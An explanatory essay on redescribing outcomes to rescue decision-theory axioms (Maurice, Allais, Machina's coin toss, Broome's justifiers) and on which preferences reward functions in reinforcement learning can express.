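The best-known example is the philosopher John Broome's fictional character Maurice, whose reasons Filipović (2024) gives in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks staying at home when he could be climbing would be cowardly. He doesn't think choosing Rome over the mountains is cowardly, because he sees that choice as cultured.

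Home appears in two of these choices, and it is cowardly in only one of them. Splitting it gives a single ranking:

home, not cowardly ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home, cowardly

Utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 represent this ranking, and all three of Maurice's choices agree with it. The new description also determines what he should choose when all three options are available, which the cycle did not. Staying at home would then mean turning down the mountains, so it would be the cowardly outcome, and Rome would be best.

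The choices alone don't show which outcome to split. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, imagines a woman called Mauricette who makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, and she likes Rome even more. But going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick, so she chooses home over Rome. Her preferences become consistent if Rome is split, which gives the ranking Rome without homesickness, the mountains, home, Rome with homesickness. If all three options are available, she should go to the mountains, because Rome would make her homesick. An assistant that knew only the choices could not tell whether its user had Maurice's reasons or Mauricette's.

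Mamou distinguishes Maurice's two outcomes as "home when the alternative was Rome" and "home when the alternative was mountaineering". These labels also remove the cycle, but they don't cover staying home when both Rome and mountaineering were available. The label "cowardly" covers that case because it applies to menus that Maurice has never faced.

### Choices that depend on the menu

The economist Amartya Sen gave examples in which a person's choice between two options changes when a third appears. For example, someone who is offered three pieces of cake takes the medium one, but if the largest is removed, she takes the smallest. This breaks the rule about irrelevant alternatives, which most of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects accepted.

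Suppose someone takes the middle piece from a plate of three, but takes the smallest when the largest has been removed. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, explain that she is being polite and doesn't want to take the largest piece on the plate. Suppose she values the pieces at 1, 2 and 3 for their size, and subtracts 5 from whichever is the largest on the plate. The three pieces are then worth 1, 2 and −2 to her, so she takes the middle one. When only the smaller two are left, they are worth 1 and −3, so she takes the smallest. If she values pieces the same way on a plate of four, she will take the second-largest, which someone could test.

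In another of Sen's examples, a person accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays away if he offers her a choice of tea or cocaine. She does so because she has learned something about her host from the longer menu, not because of a rule of manners, and she would also stay away if a neighbour had told her. Baccelli and Mongin describe a treatment by the economist Walter Bossert in which the invitation is a choice under uncertainty. Tea could mean tea in a house with or without cocaine, and the offer of cocaine removes the doubt. The designer therefore needs to describe the house well, but doesn't need to mention the menu. By contrast, a piece of cake can be the largest on the plate only in relation to the other pieces.

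In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. He did not offer these examples to defend redescription, but redescription also depends on such outside information. A designer who adds politeness to the description of the cake relies on what she knows about manners, because the woman would make the same choices if she simply liked middling pieces on large plates.

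### The Allais choices

Suppose nothing, $1m and $5m have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.5. Without redescription, B scores 1.04 and beats A, which scores 1. Now split "nothing" in two, and take off 5 for "nothing, having refused a sure million". This outcome occurs only on ticket 1 under B, so the scores become:

A = 1

B = 0.10 × 1.5 + 0.89 × 1 + 0.01 × (−5) = 0.99

C = 0.11 × 1 = 0.11

D = 0.10 × 1.5 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.15

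A now ranks above B and D above C, as many people prefer. Independence had linked the two choices because B and D contained the same gamble on tickets 1 to 11. They no longer do, so someone who prefers A to B no longer has to prefer C to D. Baccelli and Mongin think this achieves little, since the axiom now permits the Allais preferences without supporting them, though that might not matter to a designer who only wants a utility function.

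The penalty for drawing ticket 1 under B has to exceed 4 for A to beat B. But the same penalty under D would push D below C. So the explanation works only if drawing ticket 1 is worse under B than under D, and it isn't obvious why it should be. In both cases she has won nothing and would have won $1m by choosing differently. Baccelli and Mongin show that theories of regret that compare the two lotteries ticket by ticket cannot produce the Allais pattern, for this reason.

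They also object that the redescription is incomplete. Someone who takes A and draws one of tickets 2 to 11 has missed $5m, and presumably she can regret that too. If that regret lowers her utility by more than 0.1, the expected utility of A falls below 0.99 and she should take B after all.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, do derive the pattern from regret, but they assume instead that each lottery has its own draw. They use a later version of the problem, in which most people prefer $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. In the second choice, someone who picks the $3,000 lottery has a 15% chance of winning nothing while the other lottery pays $4,000. If she picks the $4,000 lottery, she has a 20% chance of winning nothing while the other pays $3,000.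 If regret rises steeply enough with the amount missed, the 15% chance of missing $4,000 is worse than the 20% chance of missing $3,000, so she picks the $4,000 lottery. In the first choice, only the gamble can leave her with nothing, so she takes the sure $3,000.

So regret over the amount missed can explain the choices if the lotteries have separate draws, but not if a single ticket determines the outcome of both. A person who looks at the hundred tickets and still prefers A and D may mind something else, such as having given up a certainty, or may just dislike risk.

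### A treat and a coin toss

The economist Mark Machina imagined a mother with one treat and two children. She is indifferent between giving it to her daughter and giving it to her son, but she would rather toss a coin than do either. These preferences violate independence, which implies that replacing one outcome in a lottery with an equally good one makes no difference. The coin toss should therefore be as good as giving the treat to either child.

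No choice of utilities for the two gifts can make the toss come out best, even if she has a favourite, because an average of two values is never greater than both (Bradley and Stefánsson 2015, *Counterfactual Desirability*). If each gift is worth 1, for example, the toss is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. The missing attribute is whether the treat was allotted fairly. If a child's getting the treat by a fair toss is worth 1.2, and getting it outright is worth 1, she prefers the toss.

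In Machina's story, the losing child then asks for another toss, arguing that his mother prefers tossing to giving. He has a point under the short description, and he would have the same point after every toss. Under the longer one, handing over the treat now completes a fair allotment worth 1.2, and another toss would add nothing because he has already had his chance.

### Feelings, facts and what might have happened

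Mauricette's homesickness is a feeling, while turning down the mountains and tossing a coin are actions an observer could record. A designer can easily confuse these two kinds of attribute, because the same choices often fit both. Suppose the 5 points in the Allais calculation stand for a painful feeling of regret. An assistant could spare its user the pain by choosing B for her and never mentioning A, and B would then score 1.04 and be the better choice. But if she minds the refusal of a sure million, whether or not she ever finds out about it, secrecy doesn't help and the assistant should take A.

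When a coin toss decides the outcome, Bradley and Stefánsson think the designer has to explain what makes the result fair, not just label it "fair". They consider a hospital with one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally and have equal rights to it. If the hospital draws lots and Ann wins, Bob dies. The result is fair because Bob would have lived had the draw gone the other way, so its fairness depends on something that didn't happen.

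Attributes like this fit badly with a theory that values each outcome separately and then averages the values. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes preferences over every lottery over the outcomes, including lotteries that give one outcome for certain. One of these would give, with certainty, "Ann gets the kidney in a draw that Bob could have won". But if that outcome is certain, Bob could not have won. The attribute depends on the whole lottery, so it makes no sense to move the outcome and its attribute into a different lottery, as the theorem does to measure utility.

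Adding disappointment to outcomes causes a similar problem. B pays $1.39m on average and D pays $0.5m, so winning nothing falls much further short of expectations under B. Baccelli and Mongin show that a theory of disappointment can reproduce the Allais choices on this basis. But in that theory the prizes on tickets 12 to 100 affect how bad it is to draw ticket 1, which is the kind of influence independence was supposed to exclude.

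Bradley and Stefánsson respond by changing the theory. They start from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which the value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, and nobody has to rank impossible outcomes. They then add propositions about what would have happened, so that a fair draw becomes "Ann gets the kidney if the coin lands heads, and Bob if it lands tails". The value of Ann getting the kidney on heads can now depend on who would have got it on tails. This is no longer expected utility theory in the usual sense, which assumes that only what actually happens matters. Broome found that assumption attractive, and asked how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does. Bradley and Stefánsson think it can, and that regret and fairness are good examples.

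Koch and colleagues keep all four axioms but define an outcome to include what the person chose, what she got, and what each of the other choices would have brought. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies directly to lotteries over these more detailed outcomes, so preferences over them that satisfy the axioms have an ordinary utility function. However, the person must then rank some odd possibilities, including policies that depend on knowing in advance how every option will turn out. The outcomes also leave out the other ways the same choice might have turned out, so this approach suits preferences about regret better than preferences about fair chances.

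The preferences stay consistent only while the extra information remains in the description of the outcomes. Koch and colleagues show this with a cycle of lotteries like Butler and Pogrebna's, in which A tends to pay more than B, B more than C, and C more than A. Suppose a person scores 1 when her lottery pays more than the alternative and 0 when it doesn't. Choosing A over B then has an expected score of 5/9, as does choosing B over C or C over A. The three opposite choices have an expected score of 4/9. These scores rank the six choices consistently as long as each choice is described together with its alternative. If the alternatives are left out, the preferences among A, B and C form a cycle again.

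The problem extends beyond this example. Koch and colleagues restate a theorem about choices between two lotteries whose results may be correlated in any way. It implies that such a utility function is guaranteed to avoid cycles between the bare lotteries only if the part that depends on both results is the same whichever lottery the person picks. That part then cancels out and never affects a choice. So a designer can't use regret to explain someone's choices and then drop it to get a simple ranking of the options.

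### What a designer gains

If redescribing the outcomes makes the preferences consistent, the designer can represent them with an ordinary utility function and use the usual methods again. For example, suppose the outcomes now include having refused a sure million. A then has a higher expected utility than B, and D has a higher one than C, so an assistant no longer has to model someone with the Allais preferences as choosing at random.

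Adding attributes also gives the designer a stated reason that she can check. If Maurice really thinks that staying at home is cowardly, he should be happy to stay there once a doctor has forbidden him to climb. The Allais penalty gives a more exact prediction. If B keeps its 10% chance of $5m but pays nothing with probability p and $1m otherwise, its score is 0.15 + (0.9 − p) − 5p = 1.05 − 6p, which exceeds A's score of 1 when p is below 1 in 120. Someone who still refuses B when p is 1 in 1,000 has a much larger penalty than 5, or a different reason. New choices like these are probably better evidence than asking the person directly. As Baccelli and Mongin say, the person may be able to tell you that she would regret taking B, but that doesn't mean she divides up the outcomes as the theorist does.

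Such checks don't show whether an attribute ought to count. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, whose criticism Koch and colleagues were answering, imagine a choice between two guns in Russian roulette. The first kills with probability 1/6 and the second with probability 1/7. Their utility function gives 1 point if the first gun spares you when the second would have killed you, and half a point for the reverse. If the guns are independent, the first has an expected score of 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 and the second has half of 1/6 × 6/7, or 3/42, so the function ranks the more dangerous gun higher.

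Koch and colleagues describe a judge who can either release people before trial, in which case 5/6 of them will avoid rearrest, or impose cash bail, in which case 6/7 will. Bail prevents some rearrests and causes others. The judge gives each rearrest it prevents half the weight of each one it causes, because she thinks the state should be especially careful not to do harm, so she prefers release. Many people would find that defensible, though the arithmetic is the same as in the gun example.

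The axioms can't distinguish the judge from the roulette player, so the designer has to decide which attributes may count. Without a restriction, the designer could find an attribute to make any choices consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a framework by Franz Dietrich and Christian List that represents preferences as depending on the properties a person sees in each option, including those the option has only in a particular context. The framework lets the theorist specify which of these properties are legitimate reasons.

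## What prevents added attributes from justifying any preference at all?

If a designer may split an outcome whenever two choices conflict, transitivity no longer rules anything out. Broome, who invented Maurice, called this the emptiness problem. Filipović illustrates it with an investor called Herb, who wants only the highest return and is choosing among shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen. Herb hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could buy Volkswagen, or Volkswagen when he could buy Renault, but he likes the idea of buying Fiat when he could buy Renault. He therefore picks Fiat over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen, and Volkswagen over Fiat.

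Fiat will pay him the same whichever share he turns down, so these preferences look like a muddle. But a designer can split "Fiat" as easily as "home":

Fiat, having refused Renault ≻ Renault ≻ Volkswagen ≻ Fiat, having refused Volkswagen

The cycle has gone, and all three of Herb's choices agree with the ranking.

### Counting the labels

Suppose someone compares any three options, A, B and C, in pairs, and the designer labels each option with the one it was up against. This produces six outcomes, such as "A, having refused B" and "A, having refused C", and each appears in only one comparison. The designer can therefore fit any answers by assigning a utility of 1 to each outcome the person picked and 0 to each one she turned down. Leaving ties aside, there are eight possible sets of answers. Six correspond to a ranking of A, B and C and the other two are cycles, so transitivity rules out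 a quarter of them when the options are unlabelled but none when they are labelled.

For longer lists of options, transitivity rules out almost every possible set of answers. Ten options make 45 pairs and about 35 trillion possible sets of answers, of which only 3.6 million correspond to a ranking. Someone who answered at random would have roughly one chance in ten million of being consistent. If a person's 45 answers do form a ranking, the designer has learned a good deal about that person and can record all the answers in ten numbers. With the labels, the designer needs 90 numbers to record the same answers.

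Like the labels that named what Maurice had turned down, these labels give an AI no guidance when the menu changes, for example when Herb can buy any of the three shares. If the labels also include the date, Monday's choice between Fiat and Renault is no evidence about the same choice on Tuesday. Even the subjects who gave Nielsen and Rehbeck two different answers to the same question would then be consistent.

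For Maurice's three choices, his redescription rules out no more than Herb's does, even though Herb's label is silly. Maurice's four outcomes form a chain, and each of the three questions compares two neighbouring outcomes, so any answers would have fitted. The label "cowardly" is better only because of what it predicts about other menus.

### Utility over complete histories

Researchers in AI safety ran into the same problem while debating whether advanced AI would pursue goals single-mindedly. Some argued that it would, because a sufficiently capable system would maximise expected utility. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes and then disputes an objection by the researcher Rohin Shah, who points out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that just twitches on the ground can be described as maximising expected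 utility if outcomes are complete histories of the world, including the robot's own movements. The utility function only has to assign 1 to whatever the robot in fact does after each history and 0 to anything else. If utility can depend on anything at all, knowing that a system maximises it doesn't help us predict what the system will do.

Hibbard (2014) had noted in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that treating histories as outcomes can leave two options with no common outcomes for the independence axiom to cancel. All an AI system knows about an outcome is its history of actions and observations, so he takes that history as the most general description of an outcome. Two histories that contain different actions at the same step are different histories. In the Allais choices, "took A and received $1m" and "took B and received $1m" are therefore separate outcomes, and A and B no longer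 share an 89% chance of the same outcome. Hibbard thinks the system can still choose if its preferences are complete and transitive, but he warns that a system that violates independence may change its decisions in unintuitive ways as its probabilities change.

Grace first replies to Shah that his argument concerns what is logically possible, whereas people who worry about AI want to know what is likely. Consistency could make some kinds of behaviour much more probable without excluding any. Her second reply is that finding a consistent interpretation of behaviour doesn't show that the behaviour is consistent. She imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than she had for $5. The assistant may have wanted exactly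 that sequence of purchases, but if it has separate preferences for saving money and for better memberships, and weighs them differently each time, then it is wasting money by its own standards, and it or its makers have a reason to change it.

This reply depends on the system having preferences that are distinct from its behaviour, and Grace admits that it isn't obvious what those would be. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars, one happy to be there and the other unable to agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars behave identically for now, but the second will probably drive off once the couple stops arguing. The comparison is persuasive for couples because they can tell you what they want, whereas someone would have to find the conflicting parts of a neural network. Grace also doesn't know how strong the pressure towards consistency is, and notes that people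 have gone on making the Allais choices despite it.

Another way to give the theory content is to ask whether the utility function is shorter than the behaviour it describes. A program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the robot as well as one that models the whole world and looks up which twitch has utility 1, and it is far shorter. For a chess program, the utility function is usually the shorter description, since most people would predict its moves better by assuming it is trying to win than by working through its code.

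It also helps to know what the system would have done in other circumstances. Suppose it takes A after a certain history, but would have taken B after the same history if it had thought the odds of winning were better. A function that assigns 1 to taking A after that history can't represent the switch. The designer needs a function that depends on the prizes, unless she includes the system's beliefs in the history.

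She could instead restrict utility to snapshots of the world, with no record of how things came about. That would exclude the trick with the robot, but it would also exclude the case of Machina's mother, because a snapshot of her daughter eating the treat doesn't show whether anyone tossed a coin.

### A choice that nobody can offer

Labels that name the rejected option also create comparisons that can never take place. Suppose an assistant is trying to learn whether Maurice prefers "home, having refused Rome" to "home, having refused the mountains". It has to offer him home and Rome to make the first available, and home and the mountains to make the second available. If it offers all three, he can only get "home, having refused both". If it offers just the two versions of home, he has refused neither Rome nor the mountains, so neither label is accurate. Letting him choose between the two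 menus doesn't help, because if he picks the menu with Rome and then stays at home, he has also passed up the mountains.

The same applies to most pairs of labelled outcomes. With three options, the six outcomes form 15 pairs, and a person can face only three of them. With ten options, she can face only 45 of the 4,005 pairs.

A system that learns from choices therefore gets no information about the rest. In the Condorcet example, no rewards fitted the judges' answers. With labelled outcomes, a reward model can fit them exactly by placing each winner 0.69 above the response it beat. But adding 100 to both rewards in any one pair would leave the predicted answers unchanged, so the data do not determine how an outcome in one pair compares with an outcome in another. If the developers add a small penalty for large rewards, as they often do, every winner gets about 0.35 and every loser about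 −0.35. The model then treats all three winners as equally good only because of this penalty.

James Dreier thought that people could answer such questions even though they can't act on the answers. According to Filipović, Dreier calls these answers non-practical preferences and uses them to decide whether someone's preferences are really transitive. Maurice's new ranking puts "home, not cowardly" above Rome and Rome above mountaineering, so he also has to prefer "home, not cowardly" to mountaineering. He can imagine choosing between home and the mountains if staying home weren't cowardly. If he would then stay home, his preferences count as transitive. If he would still climb, or if he had never noticed the cycle and doesn't care what the alternatives were, they are intransitive. Expected utility theory already relies on such preferences, since Savage's version has people rank acts that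 lead to the same outcome whatever happens, and those acts hardly ever exist.

The test passes some people it should fail. Herb, for example, can sincerely say that he would prefer Fiat-when-the-alternative-was-Renault to Volkswagen, and so he passes. Mamou shows that the test can also fail people who have reasons for their preferences. Mauricette stays at home because Rome would make her homesick, but she likes skiing better than being at home, so she does not prefer "home, having refused Rome" to the mountains. She fails a test designed for Maurice, though her preferences seem no less reasonable than his. Alanis has the same reasons as Mauricette, but she is so relieved not to be homesick in Rome that she enjoys "home, having refused Rome" more than skiing. She passes, but that preference does not explain her cycle. Dreier could ask about every impossible pair, but that would take 12 questions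 for three holidays and 3,960 for ten.

An attribute with some content, such as cowardice, avoids part of this difficulty because it doesn't depend only on the menu. If Maurice came back from a hard climb yesterday, he presumably wouldn't think it cowardly to stay at home today. The assistant can then offer him home or the mountains, and learn from his choice whether he prefers "home, not cowardly" to mountaineering. It could never offer him a choice between "home, having refused Rome" and mountaineering.

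### Which differences may count?

Many designers would like to require only that people's preferences be consistent, without taking a view on what people should want. Philosophers call this position moderate Humeanism, after David Hume, who thought it no more contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger than the reverse. Broome argues against this position. If a person may split outcomes however she likes, any preferences she has can count as consistent. Limiting how she may split them requires someone to say that certain preferences are irrational even on their own.

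Broome accepts the second alternative. He would count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other, and he calls such a difference a justifier. He also states the rule in another form, which lets Herb treat the two versions of Fiat as different outcomes but requires him to be indifferent between them. Herb's preferences are then cyclic again, because he still prefers Fiat-having-refused-Renault to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat-having-refused-Volkswagen, and he must be indifferent between the two Fiats. Maurice avoids a cycle if staying at home really is cowardly when he could be climbing, because the cowardice would make that outcome worse, and for Broome a justifier has to change how good the outcome is.

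This gives the right verdict on both men, but Filipović describes a harder case. Suppose Maurice isn't worried about cowardice, but if he stays at home he will watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing that after refusing to visit some. Feeling silly is a justifier if it makes staying at home worse, but on Broome's account one can't settle that without already knowing whether Maurice may reasonably treat the two evenings as different. If silliness counts, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred shouldn't, since both are unpleasant feelings caused by a rejected alternative. If it doesn't count, Maurice will want to know why he should be rational when that means giving up something he cares about. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Decision Theory and Rationality* describes a related objection by the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez. He objects that a theory about which outcomes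 are better, rather than which ones a person prefers, can't guide her because she has no way to use betterness in her reasoning. An AI system is in the same position, and needs somebody to supply the list of justifiers.

Mamou would let the person choosing decide which attributes count. He argues that decision theory has always assumed that the description of an outcome contains everything relevant to her. We can ask whether her preferences are consistent only once she has such a description, and we need a separate theory to judge whether the description is acceptable. One advantage is that she can't invent a new attribute after someone has caught her in a cycle. But Herb would include Volkswagen's presence from the start, because it matters to him.

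Filipović thinks any view of this kind will be too permissive, because the same interests determine both how finely a person divides the outcomes and how she ranks them. If she values one outcome differently in two comparisons, she normally has a reason, and that reason becomes the attribute. Banning attributes that merely name the alternative wouldn't help much, because Herb could still say that Italian shares do worse alongside German ones because Germany dominated Italy in the Second World War.

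There may also be no acceptable level of detail between too much and too little. *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* restates a dilemma from Buchak's 2013 book. The dilemma concerns people who give extra weight to the worse results of a gamble. If the designer describes outcomes as finely as possible and puts no limits on their utilities, she can attribute any number of utility functions and any probabilities to such a person. Buchak argued that if the designer adds enough limits to avoid this, no consistent utilities will fit the person's preferences.

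In *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew sets out a way between the two. Buchak's example is a woman called Rhoda, who values a gamble by starting from its worst result and adding each improvement multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose a gamble offers prizes worth 3, 5 and 6 to her, with probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%. Its value to Rhoda is 3 + 0.7² × 2 + 0.4² × 1 = 4.14, while its expected utility is 4.8. Pettigrew labels each prize with the gamble it came from and adjusts the utilities to 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4 respectively, so that the gamble's expected utility becomes 4.14.

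Buchak concedes that this works and avoids both halves of her dilemma. Her new complaint is about what the adjusted utilities mean. Subtracting a constant from all of Rhoda's original utilities changes none of her preferences, but it can reverse the order of the adjusted utilities.

| | Worst prize | Middle prize | Best prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original utilities | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Adjusted | 5.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
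| Adjusted, after subtracting 3 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Adjusted, after subtracting 5 | −3.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The best prize ranks last in the first set of adjusted utilities, second in the next and first in the third, though Rhoda's preferences between gambles are the same throughout. If there is a fact about how she ranks these labelled prizes, the adjusted utilities don't track it. An AI could use them to reproduce her choices between gambles, but it would be wrong to treat the first set as evidence that she would rather get the worst prize. Unlike Herb's labels, the scheme still makes predictions about new gambles, because one set of original utilities and one rule about risk generate all the adjusted utilities. The designer would probably do better to use the original utilities and the rule directly.

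Filipović would stop splitting outcomes and instead identify them with things people can choose, exchange and end up with regardless of what else was on offer. Staying home would then be the same outcome whatever the alternative. History can still matter if it is part of the thing itself, as with stolen money. On this view Maurice's preferences are intransitive, but Filipović thinks they are still rational because the axioms apply only in some domains. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, also concludes that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases.

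One of Filipović's reasons is that redescription doesn't protect Maurice from a money pump. Suppose he is about to go mountaineering. He pays a little to switch to Rome, and a little more to stay at home instead. The seller then offers him the mountains again. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so he pays a third time and is back where he began. Broome thinks the seller has cheated by turning "home, not cowardly" into "home, cowardly", which he compares to stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović replies that the seller knows nothing Maurice doesn't. Both seem right, since the offer did make staying at home worse and Maurice does end up poorer with the same holiday. If so, nobody can use the money pump to argue that redescribed preferences ought to be transitive. Filipović cites a review of over 100 studies that found no evidence that people who violate the axioms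 get pumped, so it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

The proposal is weakest on what Maurice should do instead. Filipović suggests that he could take the first acceptable option, which avoids cycling through the options. If an assistant presents them, though, he will take whichever acceptable holiday it lists first. Filipović also leaves open which domains the axioms cover. To work that out, a designer would need to know when the alternatives give someone a good reason to choose differently, which is much the same thing she needed to know to pick justifiers.

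### Testing an attribute

A designer can reject most empty attributes without a complete theory of justifiers by asking for the attribute before she sees the choices it is meant to explain. Someone who looks for an attribute after seeing the choices will nearly always find one that fits. Suppose she holds back four of a user's choices and tests 20 attributes on them, each of which predicts a choice no better than a coin toss. The chance that at least one attribute gets all four right is about 72%, compared with about 6% for a single attribute that she wrote down beforehand.

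The attribute should also apply to more than one menu and carry the same utility each time. The polite cake-eater lost 5 points for taking the largest piece on the plate. Suppose there are five pieces, which she values at 1 to 5 by size. They can form 26 different plates of two or more pieces. Five numbers for size and one for politeness predict that she will take the second-largest piece from each plate. Labeling each piece with everything else on its plate would instead create 75 outcomes, each needing its own number, and predict nothing. This test would wrongly reject a real attribute that mattered only once in someone's life, but leaving it out of the objective would do little harm.

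Finally, adding the attribute has to improve the model's predictions of choices that the designer didn't use to find it. The most useful new choices are ones where the attribute and the bare label give different predictions, like Maurice's choice the day after a hard climb. Mauricette's homesickness predicts that she would happily go to Rome if she couldn't stay home because it was being redecorated.

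Herb's theory about Italian and German shares could pass all of these tests. He might announce it in advance, apply it to banks and airlines as well as carmakers, and avoid Italian shares whenever a German one is available. The attribute would then be a real part of how he chooses, and an adviser that left it out would predict his choices badly. But Herb says he wants only the highest return, and the adviser can check whether Italian shares do worse when a German one is available. If they don't, it should show him the figures before it puts his theory into its objective.

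## How are extra attributes built into a reward function?

Designers can build an extra attribute into a reward function in two ways. One is to add a record of it to the state, which describes the agent's situation at one step. In reinforcement learning, the reward usually depends only on the current state, so if someone refused a sure million ten steps ago, the refusal can affect the reward now only if the state includes a record of it. The other way, more common with language models, is to have a judge score several attributes of each response separately and then combine the scores.

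### What a reward for the current state can express

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which preferences a reward function of the usual kind can represent. Like Hibbard, they treat histories of observations and actions as outcomes. If someone's preferences between lotteries over histories satisfy the four expected-utility axioms, every history has a utility, and the designer can set each step's reward to the amount that step adds to the history's utility. But that amount may depend on everything that happened earlier.

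For the reward to depend only on the latest step, the preferences must also meet a condition about timing. Adding the same first step to any two histories must multiply the difference in value between them by a factor between 0 and 1, and this factor may depend only on the added step. In other words, what has already happened can make the rest matter less, but it can't turn the worse continuation into the better one. The utility of a step t followed by a history h then has the form

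u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

Some ordinary preferences fail this condition. Suppose Machina's mother has a treat to give away every day and wants her children to take turns, so she prefers to give today's treat to whichever child didn't get yesterday's. These preferences satisfy all four axioms, since she could value a history by how often the treat changes hands. But her preference today depends on who got yesterday's treat, so no reward that depends only on who gets today's can represent it. If the state includes who got the last treat, a reward of 1 for each change is enough. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a similar earlier result, that a designer can divide policies into good and bad ones in ways that no reward on the current state will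 reproduce.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study particular kinds of goal and require a reward function to rank all policies correctly, not just to put the right one first. The order of the other policies matters because training often fails to find the best one. If only one fixed policy had to come first, the designer could reward the agent for following it, much as Shah's utility function rewards the robot for twitching.

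Most people would rather have $900,000 for certain than a 50% chance of $2m. Expected utility theory can represent this caution with a utility function that rises more slowly as the amount grows. Skalse and Abate prove that a designer can't do the same with rewards by finding a second reward function whose total over any history is, say, the logarithm of the first one's total. No such function exists if the discount factor is constant and at least 0.5, as it nearly always is in practice. Under those conditions, if two reward functions rank all histories in the same order, one total is the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant, so the agent's attitude to risk is the same under both.

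A cautious agent should care less about an extra dollar when it already has a million, but the current state doesn't show how much it has. The proof covers every conceivable history, including many that could never occur in a given environment, so a suitable reward function can still exist for a particular environment. However, the designer would need to know that environment in detail, and the reward would no longer produce the same behaviour in a different one.

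Some ways of combining several goals also cannot be expressed as a single reward. Suppose a designer has one reward for speed and another for safety, and judges each policy by whichever of the two it does worse on. A policy that averages 5 on both should then beat one that averages 10 on speed and 2 on safety, and also one that averages 2 on speed and 10 on safety. No weighted sum with positive weights w₁ and w₂ ranks the policies this way. 5w₁ + 5w₂ would have to exceed both 10w₁ + 2w₂ and 2w₁ + 10w₂, but the average of those two is 6w₁ + 6w₂, so at least one of them is that large or larger. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward on the current state can reproduce a rule for combining several rewards only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of their averages. This also excludes rules that maximise one reward while keeping another above a minimum, and rules that give one reward strict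 priority.

Another of their examples is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state", which concerns whether the agent could return, even if it never does. In a known environment, the designer can list the states from which return is possible and penalise the rest. But no ordinary reward function expresses the instruction in every environment. Maurice's cowardice raises the same difficulty, because staying at home is cowardly only if he could have gone climbing. For an assistant to take this into account, its state must include the options that were available.

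### Adding a running total

Suppose a designer's only goal is for an agent to finish with at least 10 coins. The agent has one choice left, between 4 coins for certain and a 50% chance of 10 coins. If it already has 6 coins, it should take the 4, which brings it to 10, because the gamble would leave it short half the time. If it has none, it should gamble, because taking the 4 would certainly leave it short.

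Anyone who saw only the options and the choices would think the agent inconsistent, because choosing the gamble requires 0.5 u(10) + 0.5 u(0) to be greater than u(4), and choosing the sure 4 requires it to be less. An assistant inferring the agent's utilities from equal numbers of each choice would model the agent as choosing at random, as it did with the Allais choices. The choices also fail the timing condition, because gaining 6 coins in a first step reverses the agent's preference between the same two options.

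Including the running total in the state makes "4 coins, making 10" and "4 coins, making 4" different outcomes, worth 1 and 0, which removes the conflict. This is a redescription like Maurice's, but it uses only what the agent has received, not what it turned down. It also determines the right choice in new cases. An agent with 7 coins should take the sure 4, and an agent with 5 should gamble.

The running total is not quite enough if the agent can face the same choice more than once. The table gives the chance of finishing with at least 10 coins, assuming the agent makes the best choice afterwards.

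| Coins held | Take 4, last choice | Gamble, last choice | Take 4, one more to come | Gamble, one more to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| 6 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

An agent with 2 coins should gamble if this is its last choice, but if it has another choice after this one, it should take the sure 4 both times. So the state must also include the number of choices left. One fills in the table by working out the last choice first, then using the results to work out the choice before it. This is called dynamic programming, and many reinforcement-learning methods approximate it.

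### A general method

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, develop a general version of this method. They add a number called the stock to the state. The stock is the reward so far plus a starting value that the designer picks. If later rewards count for less, the method rescales the stock at each step to match. For the coins, she would start the stock at −10, so that it reaches zero when the agent meets its target.

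This method estimates the whole probability distribution of future reward, whereas ordinary methods estimate only its average. For each action, it adds the stock to every possible future reward and applies a function f chosen by the designer. It then takes the action with the highest average value of f. In the coin example, f(x) is 1 if x is zero or more and 0 otherwise. With 6 coins, the stock is −4. Taking the sure 4 coins brings it to 0, which scores 1. The gamble is equally likely to leave it at −4 or raise it to 6, so its average score is 0.5 and the method takes the sure 4.

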